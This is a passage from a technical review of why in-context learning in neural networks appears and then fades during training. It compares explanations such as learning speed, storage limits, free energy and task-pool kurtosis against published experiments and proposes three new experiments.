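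The kernel experiments used 16 tasks in five dimensions and up to 50,000 training sequences. The measured errors matched the theory closely, but there wasn't enough data to reach the third phase. In this setting, the rise in error on new tasks is therefore a prediction, based on a theoretical curve that extends to $10^{12}$ sequences. The kernel was also tailored to the problem by removing its useless even-degree parts, which reduced the amount of data needed.

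The third phase did appear in random-feature networks, which are two-layer networks with a frozen first layer that approximate a kernel but can train on far more data. One such network trained on about 3.4 billion sequences from eight tasks in four dimensions. Its error on new tasks was lowest after roughly a million sequences, once it had learned the degree-three part, and rose again after about 10 million, as it learned a degree-five part. Since the first layer never changed, this fading cannot come from competition between learned circuits.

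### Generalising from four tasks

If only the mean and covariance of the pool matter in the second phase, a very small pool should be enough. Turnbull and Simon chose four tasks in three dimensions with a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction, which makes them the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A random-feature network trained on these four tasks, with 96 examples per sequence, handled new tasks almost perfectly. It began to generalise after about a million sequences and had not memorised the pool after nearly a billion, although according to the theory it eventually would.

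Three tasks would not have been enough, because the network cannot recover a task along a direction in which the pool does not vary. The long sequences also made the test easier. Ridge regression is already very accurate with 96 examples and three unknowns, so memorising can improve accuracy only slightly. The experiment was a single run.

Turnbull and Simon also varied the number of tasks, $T$, from 1 to 1,024 in eight dimensions. With up to four tasks, the network did no better than dMMSE on new tasks. Its performance then improved until about 64 tasks. They think this explains the effect of task diversity that Raventós and colleagues found. But they stopped each run once the network had learned the degree-three part, whereas Raventós and colleagues measured fully trained transformers. The new experiment therefore shows how well a network can generalise at its best point in training, but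 not why some transformers seem to keep generalising that well.

### Reshaping the pool for transformers

The strongest evidence for the theory comes from 12-layer transformers, which can learn features. Turnbull and Simon trained them with Adam for 300,000 steps, without weight decay, on pools of 256 tasks in eight dimensions. All the pools had exactly the same mean and covariance but differed in kurtosis.

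| Pool of 256 tasks | Size of the fourth cumulant | Behaviour on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gaussian draws | 5.2 to 5.7 | Approaches ridge, then fades |
| Symmetric, reduced kurtosis | 2.4 | Approaches ridge, fades later |
| Symmetric, kurtosis removed | at most 0.002 | Approaches ridge, no fading within the run |

Changing the shape of the pool while keeping the number of tasks fixed was enough to delay memorising or postpone it beyond the end of the run. Turnbull and Simon conclude that it matters how Gaussian the tasks are, not how many there are. More tasks help because a larger random pool is closer to Gaussian.

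The ordinary pool is skewed and the two symmetric pools are not, so only the comparison between the symmetric pools isolates kurtosis. The procedure that built those pools also reduced the sixth cumulant. This left the third pool with little non-Gaussian structure of any kind, so its result does not show how long a transformer would take to memorise from higher cumulants alone.

Explanations based on the loss gap are harder to rule out. They also predict a delay, because dMMSE can gain less over ridge on the training tasks when the pool is closer to a Gaussian. Turnbull and Simon note that the dMMSE predictors for the three pools differ only slightly in their error on new tasks, but these explanations depend on the gap on training tasks.

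### Simple statistics first

Other research has found the same order of learning in networks trained on images and text. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They also trained identical copies on artificial images, drawn for each class from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real photographs. For about the first 50 steps, the copies classified real photographs as well as the original network did. Copies trained on more realistic artificial images, which also captured higher-order statistics, did as well for about 1,000 or 2,000 steps, depending on the quality of the images.

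Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, did the reverse, training on real data and testing on artificial data. They altered images of one class to give them the mean and covariance of another. Early in training, networks often assigned the altered images to the second class. For one architecture the rate peaked above 40%, where chance is 10%. By the end of training, the rate had often fallen below chance. Here too, a network learns a simple way of classifying images and loses it as it learns more about the same data.

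Belrose and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Pythia language models. They generated text that reproduced only the frequencies of single tokens or of neighbouring pairs. The models' loss on this text reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. They attribute the second fall to in-context learning (ICL), which lets a model pick up the simple statistics from the text it is reading. Their evidence is that the second fall and ICL coincide in time in the largest model.

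How long a network takes to learn higher-order statistics depends on the data. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) found that for about 1,000 steps, their network did equally well on real images and on Gaussian imitations with the same mean and covariance. In a simplified model, they prove that the number of samples needed to learn pairwise statistics grows in proportion to the dimension of the data, while the number needed to learn the fourth cumulant grows at least as the cube of the dimension. But if the two kinds of statistics share structure, the number needed for the fourth cumulant also grows only in proportion to the dimension.

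*Position* (2026) cautions that networks may simply favour very frequent patterns, which happen to be easy to describe with low-order statistics.

Diffusion models also provide the closest parallel to the idea that the fading solution is an underfit version of the later one. For a finite set of training images, the function with the lowest loss reproduces those images. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* describes this function as a smooth part, close to the function for the true distribution, plus a rough part specific to the training set. Networks trained on faces produced good images after about 100,000 steps and began to copy their training images after about 300 steps per image in the set, which would be around 300,000 steps for 1,000 images. The paper derives the same two timescales from the eigenvalues of a random-feature model.

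A network may learn only part of the general solution before it memorises. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) trained diffusion models on data generated by a hierarchy of grammar rules. With training sets of moderate size, the models learned only the lowest levels of the hierarchy before they began to memorise.

### Can two circuits be stages of one solution?

Turnbull and Simon restrict their analysis to linear regression with Gaussian inputs, though they believe the idea applies more widely. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) analyses kernel learners on nonlinear tasks, where the answer depends on the input only through a single hidden direction. There too, the errors on training tasks and new tasks become equal when the pool is unlimited, but this does not show whether the solution for new tasks is a truncation of the solution for training tasks.

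For balls and urns, a short calculation suggests that the fading solution is an unfinished version of the later one. Suppose the share of red balls in the urns has mean 1/2 and variance 1/12, as it would if all shares were equally likely. After $n$ balls, of which $k$ are red, the best linear estimate of the share is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. This is the counting rule, and it holds for any pool with that mean and variance, so the generalising solution again uses only the first two moments of the pool.

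The relation between the formulas for the earlier and later solutions does not show how a network implements them. In a kernel model, memorising adds new terms while the degree-three term stays in place. In the transformers that Gibson and colleagues trained on Markov chains, the task recognition head instead displaces the induction head in the second attention layer. Memorising there replaces part of the earlier computation, even if the new output refines the old one. Kernel regression also has only one outcome for a given dataset, so it cannot explain why transformers that differ only in random seed sometimes end up with different circuits.

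The two descriptions can both be true, because a wide enough task recognition head can also learn to generalise. A network that used this one circuit throughout could move from generalising to memorising by refining it.

The idea that the fading solution is an unfinished version of the later one fits the handwritten-character experiments less well. Copying a label from the context and recalling it from training give opposite answers when the labels are swapped, so neither is a rough version of the other. Underfitting could still play a part if copying leaves some loss that recall can remove, as the persistence of in-context learning with identical images suggests. Even then, the network would reduce the remaining loss by switching to a different method.

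The truncation account also differs from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* about what happens midway, since that paper describes the network's output as a weighted average of ridge and dMMSE. In the two-slope example with $y = 1$, ridge estimates 0.80 and dMMSE estimates 1.00, but the cubic stage estimates 1.03, which no weighted average of the two can produce.

Both accounts imply that a network trained for long enough on a finite pool of tasks will memorise it, but Carroll and colleagues saw networks keep the ridge solution when the pool exceeded a certain number of tasks. In the kernel theory, the pool's higher cumulants shrink with the number of tasks $T$, roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so a larger pool leaves less to memorise and the memorising terms arrive later. A kernel that needs billions of sequences to memorise a few tasks could easily appear never to memorise hundreds.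 The theory does not give the time a transformer would take, because transformers memorise far sooner than kernels do.

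## Which experiments can tell the explanations apart?

Interventions separate the explanations better than a graph of in-context learning (ICL) rising and then falling, which all of them can account for. Explanations that fit the same undisturbed run may predict different effects from removing the weight decay, widening the network or changing the pool of tasks.

The two tables below compare eight explanations under eight interventions. "Learning speed" is Nguyen and Reddy's model, in which memorising is slow and weight decay on the copying part later removes ICL. "Crowding" means the two solutions interfere with each other, and "storage limit" means the network has no room to memorise the whole pool. "Belief" is the model in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, which treats training as a shift of belief between two known strategies. A dash means the explanation makes no prediction.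 Some entries follow from an explanation's equations, although its proponents never stated them.

| Explanation | Remove weight decay | Decay on one part only | Widen the network | Equalise the two losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning speed | ICL stays | ICL fades if the decay is on copying | — | ICL still fades if the decay is on copying |
| Bias towards small weights | Switch comes much later or never | The less penalised solution wins | — | The solution with smaller weights wins |
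| Crowding | ICL still fades | Decay on recall protects ICL | ICL fades more slowly | — |
| Storage limit | — | — | Fading spreads to larger pools | — |
| Shared circuitry | ICL still fades | — | — | The faster solution stays |
| Free energy | — | — | — | The simpler solution stays |
| Belief | — | — | — | The simpler solution stays |
| Unfinished solution | ICL still fades | — | — | Nothing is left to memorise, so no fading |
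| **Observed** | ICL fades on characters and in regression | Fades with decay on attention, fades less with decay on MLPs | Slower fading on characters, more memorising on urns and Markov chains | ICL stayed on characters |

| Explanation | Raise task diversity | Change task statistics, same diversity | Fix the features | Block or supply the later solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning speed | Fading comes later | — | — | With nothing to memorise, ICL forms at least as fast |
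| Bias towards small weights | Memorising needs larger weights, so fading eventually stops | — | A switch is still possible | — |
| Crowding | — | — | — | Blocking it protects ICL |
| Storage limit | Fading stops at a finite diversity | — | — | — |
| Shared circuitry | Fading comes later | — | No circuits, so no fading of this kind | Blocking it slows ICL, and supplying the shared part speeds ICL up |
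| Free energy | Fading comes later but always comes | Timing follows the loss gap and the complexity gap | No crossover | — |
| Belief | Fading time grows faster than the pool | Timing follows the loss gap and the size of the task table | — | — |
| Unfinished solution | Fading comes later, as a random pool nears a Gaussian | Timing follows the shape of the pool | Fading continues | Nobody can block it without blocking the earlier solution too |
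| **Observed** | Later in every task, with a finite limit in dispute | Less kurtosis, later fading | Fading in random-feature networks | ICL slower without it in a two-layer network |

Nearly half of the entries are dashes, so many of the experiments researchers have run could not have produced evidence against most of the explanations.

The free energy entry under "Fix the features" is the least obvious. Carroll and colleagues compare two local minima of the loss, one for ridge and one for dMMSE. If the features are frozen and the loss is the squared error, the loss is quadratic in the remaining weights, so it cannot have separate minima for ridge and dMMSE. Random-feature networks still pass close to ridge and then leave it, so at least this instance of fading needs another explanation.

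### Which explanations are rivals?

Two explanations are rivals only if some result could support one and count against the other, and several pairs don't meet this condition. For example, the belief model describes a network's outputs, while Gibson and colleagues describe the circuits that produce them. A growing belief in memorising and the replacement of an induction head by a task recognition head could be the same event described at two levels.

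The belief model and the free energy formula both weigh a gap in loss against a gap in complexity, but they differ in how the two sides of that comparison grow during training. Wurgaft and colleagues call Carroll and colleagues' work complementary to theirs.

Halving the loss gap made the switch a little over twice as late in the earlier free-energy example, but makes it four times as late in the belief model with $\alpha = 0.5$. An experimenter could therefore tell the two explanations apart by changing the gap while keeping the complexity of both predictors fixed, provided that $\alpha$ is estimated from other runs.

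Other pairs of explanations make conflicting predictions. The belief model predicts that a network's output midway through the change will lie between the outputs of the two predictors, whereas a partly learned dMMSE can overshoot both. In the shared-circuitry explanation, the later solution helps ICL to form, but in Nguyen and Reddy's model ICL forms without that help. Both have support, from networks with different designs. Copying formed unaided in a one-layer network, while in a two-layer network it stalled until Singh and colleagues supplied a second layer that had already learned to match and copy. The remaining question is how often real networks resemble each case.

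Turnbull and Simon's fixed-feature networks show that fading can occur without competing circuits, but they don't show whether competing circuits cause it in a particular transformer.

### How fading time grows with diversity

Almost every explanation predicts that a more diverse pool delays fading, so observing a delay is only weak evidence for any one of them. The explanations differ on how fast the delay grows with diversity and whether it becomes infinite. The published measurements are hard to compare because each study defines the moment of fading differently.

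| Task | What counts as the moment of fading | How it grows with diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, 2023 networks | The network starts to move away from ridge | $M^{0.47}$ |
| Regression, 2025 networks | Loss on new tasks is at its lowest | About $M^{0.84}$, counted in steps |
| Markov chains | Training loss falls below the counting predictor's | $(7{,}000 - K)^{-2}$ |
| Balls and urns | The network is halfway between the two predictors | Faster than in proportion |

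The exponent of 0.84 comes from comparing Carroll and colleagues' networks trained on 16 tasks with those trained on 128. Their learning rate was still rising at the time. If each step is weighted by its learning rate, the exponent is about 1.7. Growth in the same runs is therefore slower than proportional when all steps count equally, but faster than proportional when they are weighted.

The learning rate also complicates the result for urns. Wurgaft and colleagues lowered it during these runs, and they attribute the unexpectedly slow memorising of the two largest pools to the effect of this schedule wearing off. A model nearing its storage limit would also memorise large pools more slowly. This is unlikely here because even the largest pool had only 512 urns with eight types of ball, but the confound would matter in a harder task.

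Wurgaft and colleagues point out that their formula allows the fading time to approach infinity as the two predictors become nearly identical. This differs from a storage limit, because with a finite pool the loss gap stays above zero and the formula always gives a finite time, even if that time is too long to reach in practice.

For Markov chains, one can calculate how large a pool would be needed to tell a storage limit from unlimited growth. Suppose the loss gap in the free energy formula shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of chains $K$. If the complexity gap grows in proportion to $K$, the fading time grows as $K^2$, ignoring the logarithm. If the complexity gap instead levels off, as Carroll and colleagues' estimates did for regression above 32 tasks, the fading time grows only in proportion to $K$. The table gives each law's fading time relative to that for a pool of 1,000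 chains, leaving out the linear offset in Gibson and colleagues' fit.

| Chains, $K$ | Limit at 7,000 | Growth as $K^2$ | Growth as $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 6,000 | 36 | 36 | 6 |
| 6,500 | 144 | 42 | 6.5 |
| 7,500 | Never | 56 | 7.5 |

An experiment with only 1,000 and 4,000 chains could not distinguish the limit from proportional growth, and one with only 1,000 and 6,000 could not distinguish it from quadratic growth. Pools of 7,500 chains would be a better test. Under quadratic growth, memorising should take about 56 times as long with 7,500 chains as with 1,000, so seeing none after several times that wait would be evidence against quadratic growth. This requires runs far longer than the ones that produced the estimate of 7,000.

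A confirmed limit would refute the claim that every finite pool eventually gets memorised, but not the free energy formula. That claim is also part of the kernel account, which treats the pool's shape as more important than the number of tasks. A plot of fading time against diversity alone cannot separate the effect of shape from the effect of number, because random sampling changes both together.

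### Fading without weight decay

Networks trained without weight decay lost their earlier solution in the 2023 character experiments and in the regression experiments by Carroll and colleagues and by Turnbull and Simon, so fading does not require weight decay. Weight decay can still be enough to cause fading in some networks, and four results on copying labels are consistent with each other if fading has two separate causes.

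| | No weight decay | Decay mainly on the attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| The matching item is a different drawing | ICL fades (12-layer network, 2023) | ICL fades (12-layer network, 2023) |
| The matching item is identical | ICL stays (two-layer network, 2025) | ICL fades (Nguyen and Reddy's one-layer network) |

The two causes would be a penalty on the copying circuit and imperfect matching, and either would be enough to make the transient solution fade. Comparing only the two left-hand results would suggest that the loss gap is the only cause, and comparing only the two lower results would suggest that weight decay is.

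The pattern is only suggestive because the four results come from three networks that differ in depth, number of labels and whether they have MLP layers. Nobody seems to have tested all four combinations in one network.

### What the equal-loss test excludes

Singh and colleagues predicted from their model of shared circuitry that ICL would last if the matching image was identical to the query, but several other explanations in the first table predict this too. The result is good evidence that the loss gap drives the fading on characters, but not of much else.

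The experiment recorded which solution controlled the answers, not the final loss that each solution would reach by itself, so the evidence is less direct than it sounds. Identical images also make matching easier to learn, which could make ICL appear earlier and leave less error for the later solution to train on. It would help to vary the fraction of sequences that contain identical images. In the earlier calculation of how matching errors limit copying, the highest copying strength rises from 2.3 to 3.5 when the share of wrong copies falls from 1% to 0.1%. If that reasoning is right, ICL should last longer each time the fraction increases, instead of surviving only when every sequence contains identical images.

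The explanations disagree about why a solution stays when the losses are equal. In Singh and colleagues' model, the solution that arrives first stays. In the free energy formula, the simpler solution becomes increasingly probable, regardless of which came first. Under weight decay, the solution with smaller weights should be the one that remains in the end.

To tell these explanations apart, one could take a network that already uses context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), the solution that appears later in training on characters, and continue training it on identical images. If the order in which the solutions appear determines which one lasts, CIWL should remain. If ICL is the simpler solution, the free energy formula gives it the higher probability, although gradient descent might never reach it from CIWL. Singh and colleagues did continue training CIWL networks, but on the ordinary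 data, where CIWL already has the lower loss.

In Anand and colleagues' task, structural in-context learning (ICL), the kind that works on unfamiliar tokens, faded even though it was the better strategy, so a lower final loss cannot explain every case of fading.

### Predictions made in advance and curves fitted afterwards

Predictions that could have failed are stronger evidence than a fit to a known curve, because a formula with adjustable constants can often reproduce a known curve.

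The clearest numerical example is the exponent for Nguyen and Reddy's diversity threshold, where separate measurements on MLPs implied 1.43 and transformers gave 1.41. Under Gibson and colleagues' explanation, two changes to the learning speeds should raise the lower threshold, and both did. Turnbull and Simon's theory, which was not fitted to training runs, gave the order in which transformers would memorise pools with different kurtosis, but not the number of steps.

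By contrast, the estimate of 7,000 chains comes from a curve fitted to the fading times it describes. The supporting estimate of 5,000 comes from the same networks, and both are extrapolations beyond the measured range.

The belief model's close match to held-out data mostly shows that its formula interpolates well, but its forecast that fading time would grow faster than the pool was a real prediction, and the measured times agreed with it. Carroll and colleagues predicted the order of events as diversity rises, but they also expected the complexity of the dMMSE solution to keep rising, and above 32 tasks it did not.

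Singh and colleagues built their small loss function to reproduce fading, so the fact that it does is weaker evidence than the bump in CIWL's error, which they first noticed in the model.

### What a fair test needs

Experiments need enough runs with different starting weights. Singh and colleagues found that changing the starting weights changed the timing of fading, while changing the order of the training data made almost no difference. Repeating a run with only the data reshuffled would therefore understate the variation. Near a threshold, outcomes can split into two groups, as they did in Gibson and colleagues' 64 networks trained on 94 chains. If half of all networks go each way, four runs will all agree by chance one time in eight.

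**Run length and learning rate schedule.** If ICL does not fade during a run, it might still fade later. Experimenters should train the control network until its ICL fades completely, then train the altered network for several times as long. The 12-layer test with identical images did not meet this standard. Experimenters should also report the learning rate schedule and keep it the same across pools, because it strongly affects how fast fading time appears to grow.

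In experiments on characters, the Flip test separates the solutions best, whereas the IWL test cannot detect CIWL. In regression, Carroll and colleagues found that predictions at the third, fourth and fifth positions contributed most to the difference between ridge and dMMSE, so averaging over all 16 positions dilutes that difference.

Relative measures need care as well. Wurgaft and colleagues place a network $h$ between the generalising predictor $G$ and the memorising predictor $M$ with

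$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d(h, G) - d(h, M)}{d(G, M)}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two sets of predictions. Suppose the distances are 0.10 from $G$, 0.09 from $M$ and 0.02 between the predictors. The formula gives 0.75, which looks like a network three quarters of the way to memorising. In fact the network is more than four times as far from either predictor as they are from each other, and it may be using neither. Wurgaft and colleagues also report the absolute distances, which would expose such a case.

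The cleanest comparison is to copy a network from a checkpoint saved partway through training and change one thing in one of the copies. Because the copies share a history, any later difference comes from the change or from chance, so it is better to run several copies of each kind. Disabling a part of a finished network is a weaker method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI systems, notes that removing an induction head from a trained model shows that the model needs it at that checkpoint, not that the ability arose because the head formed. In Singh and colleagues' network, for example, ICL formed through other heads when they disabled the usual three from the start.

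An experiment needs a check that its intervention changed only what it was meant to change. Gibson and colleagues checked this for both of their changes to the learning speeds, but many of the interventions in the tables have no such check. Widening a network, for example, changes its storage capacity, its learning speed and the interference between its circuits at once.

### Has anyone run a direct contest?

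Gibson and colleagues' 2026 study is the closest to a head-to-head test. It compared learning speed and capacity in one network and found that each plays a role, at different levels of diversity. The evidence for learning speed is stronger, because they intervened on the learning speeds in the full transformer but tested the capacity limit mainly by fitting curves and varying a simplified network. Turnbull and Simon's transformer experiments are the next closest. Their results are evidence against the number of tasks as the main cause, but they do not distinguish the kernel account from accounts based on the loss gap.

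No published study seems to have tested two of these explanations against each other in a language model. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* concerns when induction heads form, which is very early in models of every size that have at least two layers and more than one head per layer. Finding out whether the heads later lose control of the output would take checkpoints from the rest of training and tests in which copying from the prompt and recalling from memory give different answers. The evidence of fading in BERT and Pythia comes from such tests, but without an intervention that could identify the cause.

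### Three experiments that would help

The first experiment would switch off weight decay once ICL has formed. The experimenter would train one network on characters with decay mainly on the attention weights, save it at the peak of ICL, and continue training four copies, one for each combination of decay on or off and identical or different matching images. If the two-cause reading is right, ICL should last only in the copy with identical images and no decay. If ICL fades there too, the two causes don't fully explain fading, and crowding would be worth reconsidering.

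Timing matters in this experiment. In Nguyen and Reddy's equation without decay, the time for the copying strength to grow from $w_1$ to $w_2$ is

$$\frac{e^{w_2} - e^{w_1}}{c_3},$$

where $c_3$ is the error that the memorising part still leaves. Growing from 0.57 to 3 takes about 18 units of time when $c_3 = 1$, but about 18,000 when $c_3 = 0.001$. Switching decay off after ICL has faded would therefore restore it very slowly, if at all, and an experimenter who tried only that might wrongly conclude that decay had played no part.

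A second experiment would compare pools with the same loss gap but different complexity. In eight dimensions, the corners of a cube with coordinates $+1$ and $-1$ make a pool of 256 tasks, the same number that Turnbull and Simon used. Like their pool, it has zero mean and equal variance in every direction. Its fourth cumulant has norm $\sqrt{8 \times 2^2} \approx 5.7$, and their procedure for adjusting kurtosis could produce a random symmetric pool with the same norm.

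The two pools differ greatly in how much there is to store. The random symmetric pool consists of 128 vectors and their negatives, which take 1,024 numbers to specify. The cube needs only a short rule, plus at most 64 numbers if the experimenter rotates it randomly away from the coordinate axes. Both predictors have exact formulas, so the experimenter could calculate the loss gaps before training and adjust the random pool until they match.

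If complexity matters, as in the free energy and belief accounts, the network should memorise the cube sooner. If only the loss gap matters, the transient solution should fade at about the same time on both pools. The kernel account predicts something similar, as long as the higher cumulants also stay close. The test works only if a transformer can exploit the cube's short description. Estimating the local learning coefficient of networks that have memorised each pool would show whether it does. If the estimates are equal, the comparison is uninformative.

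The third experiment would help a network reach the memorising solution above the supposed storage limit. Gibson and colleagues help a network memorise by telling its second MLP which chain produced each sequence. An experimenter could train on 7,500 chains with this hint and then gradually withdraw it. If the training loss stays below the counting predictor's, the network has room for the memorising solution, and ordinary training fails to reach it for some other reason, such as slow learning. A return to counting would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the network hit a storage limit or that it relied on the hint and never learned to recognise the chains itself.
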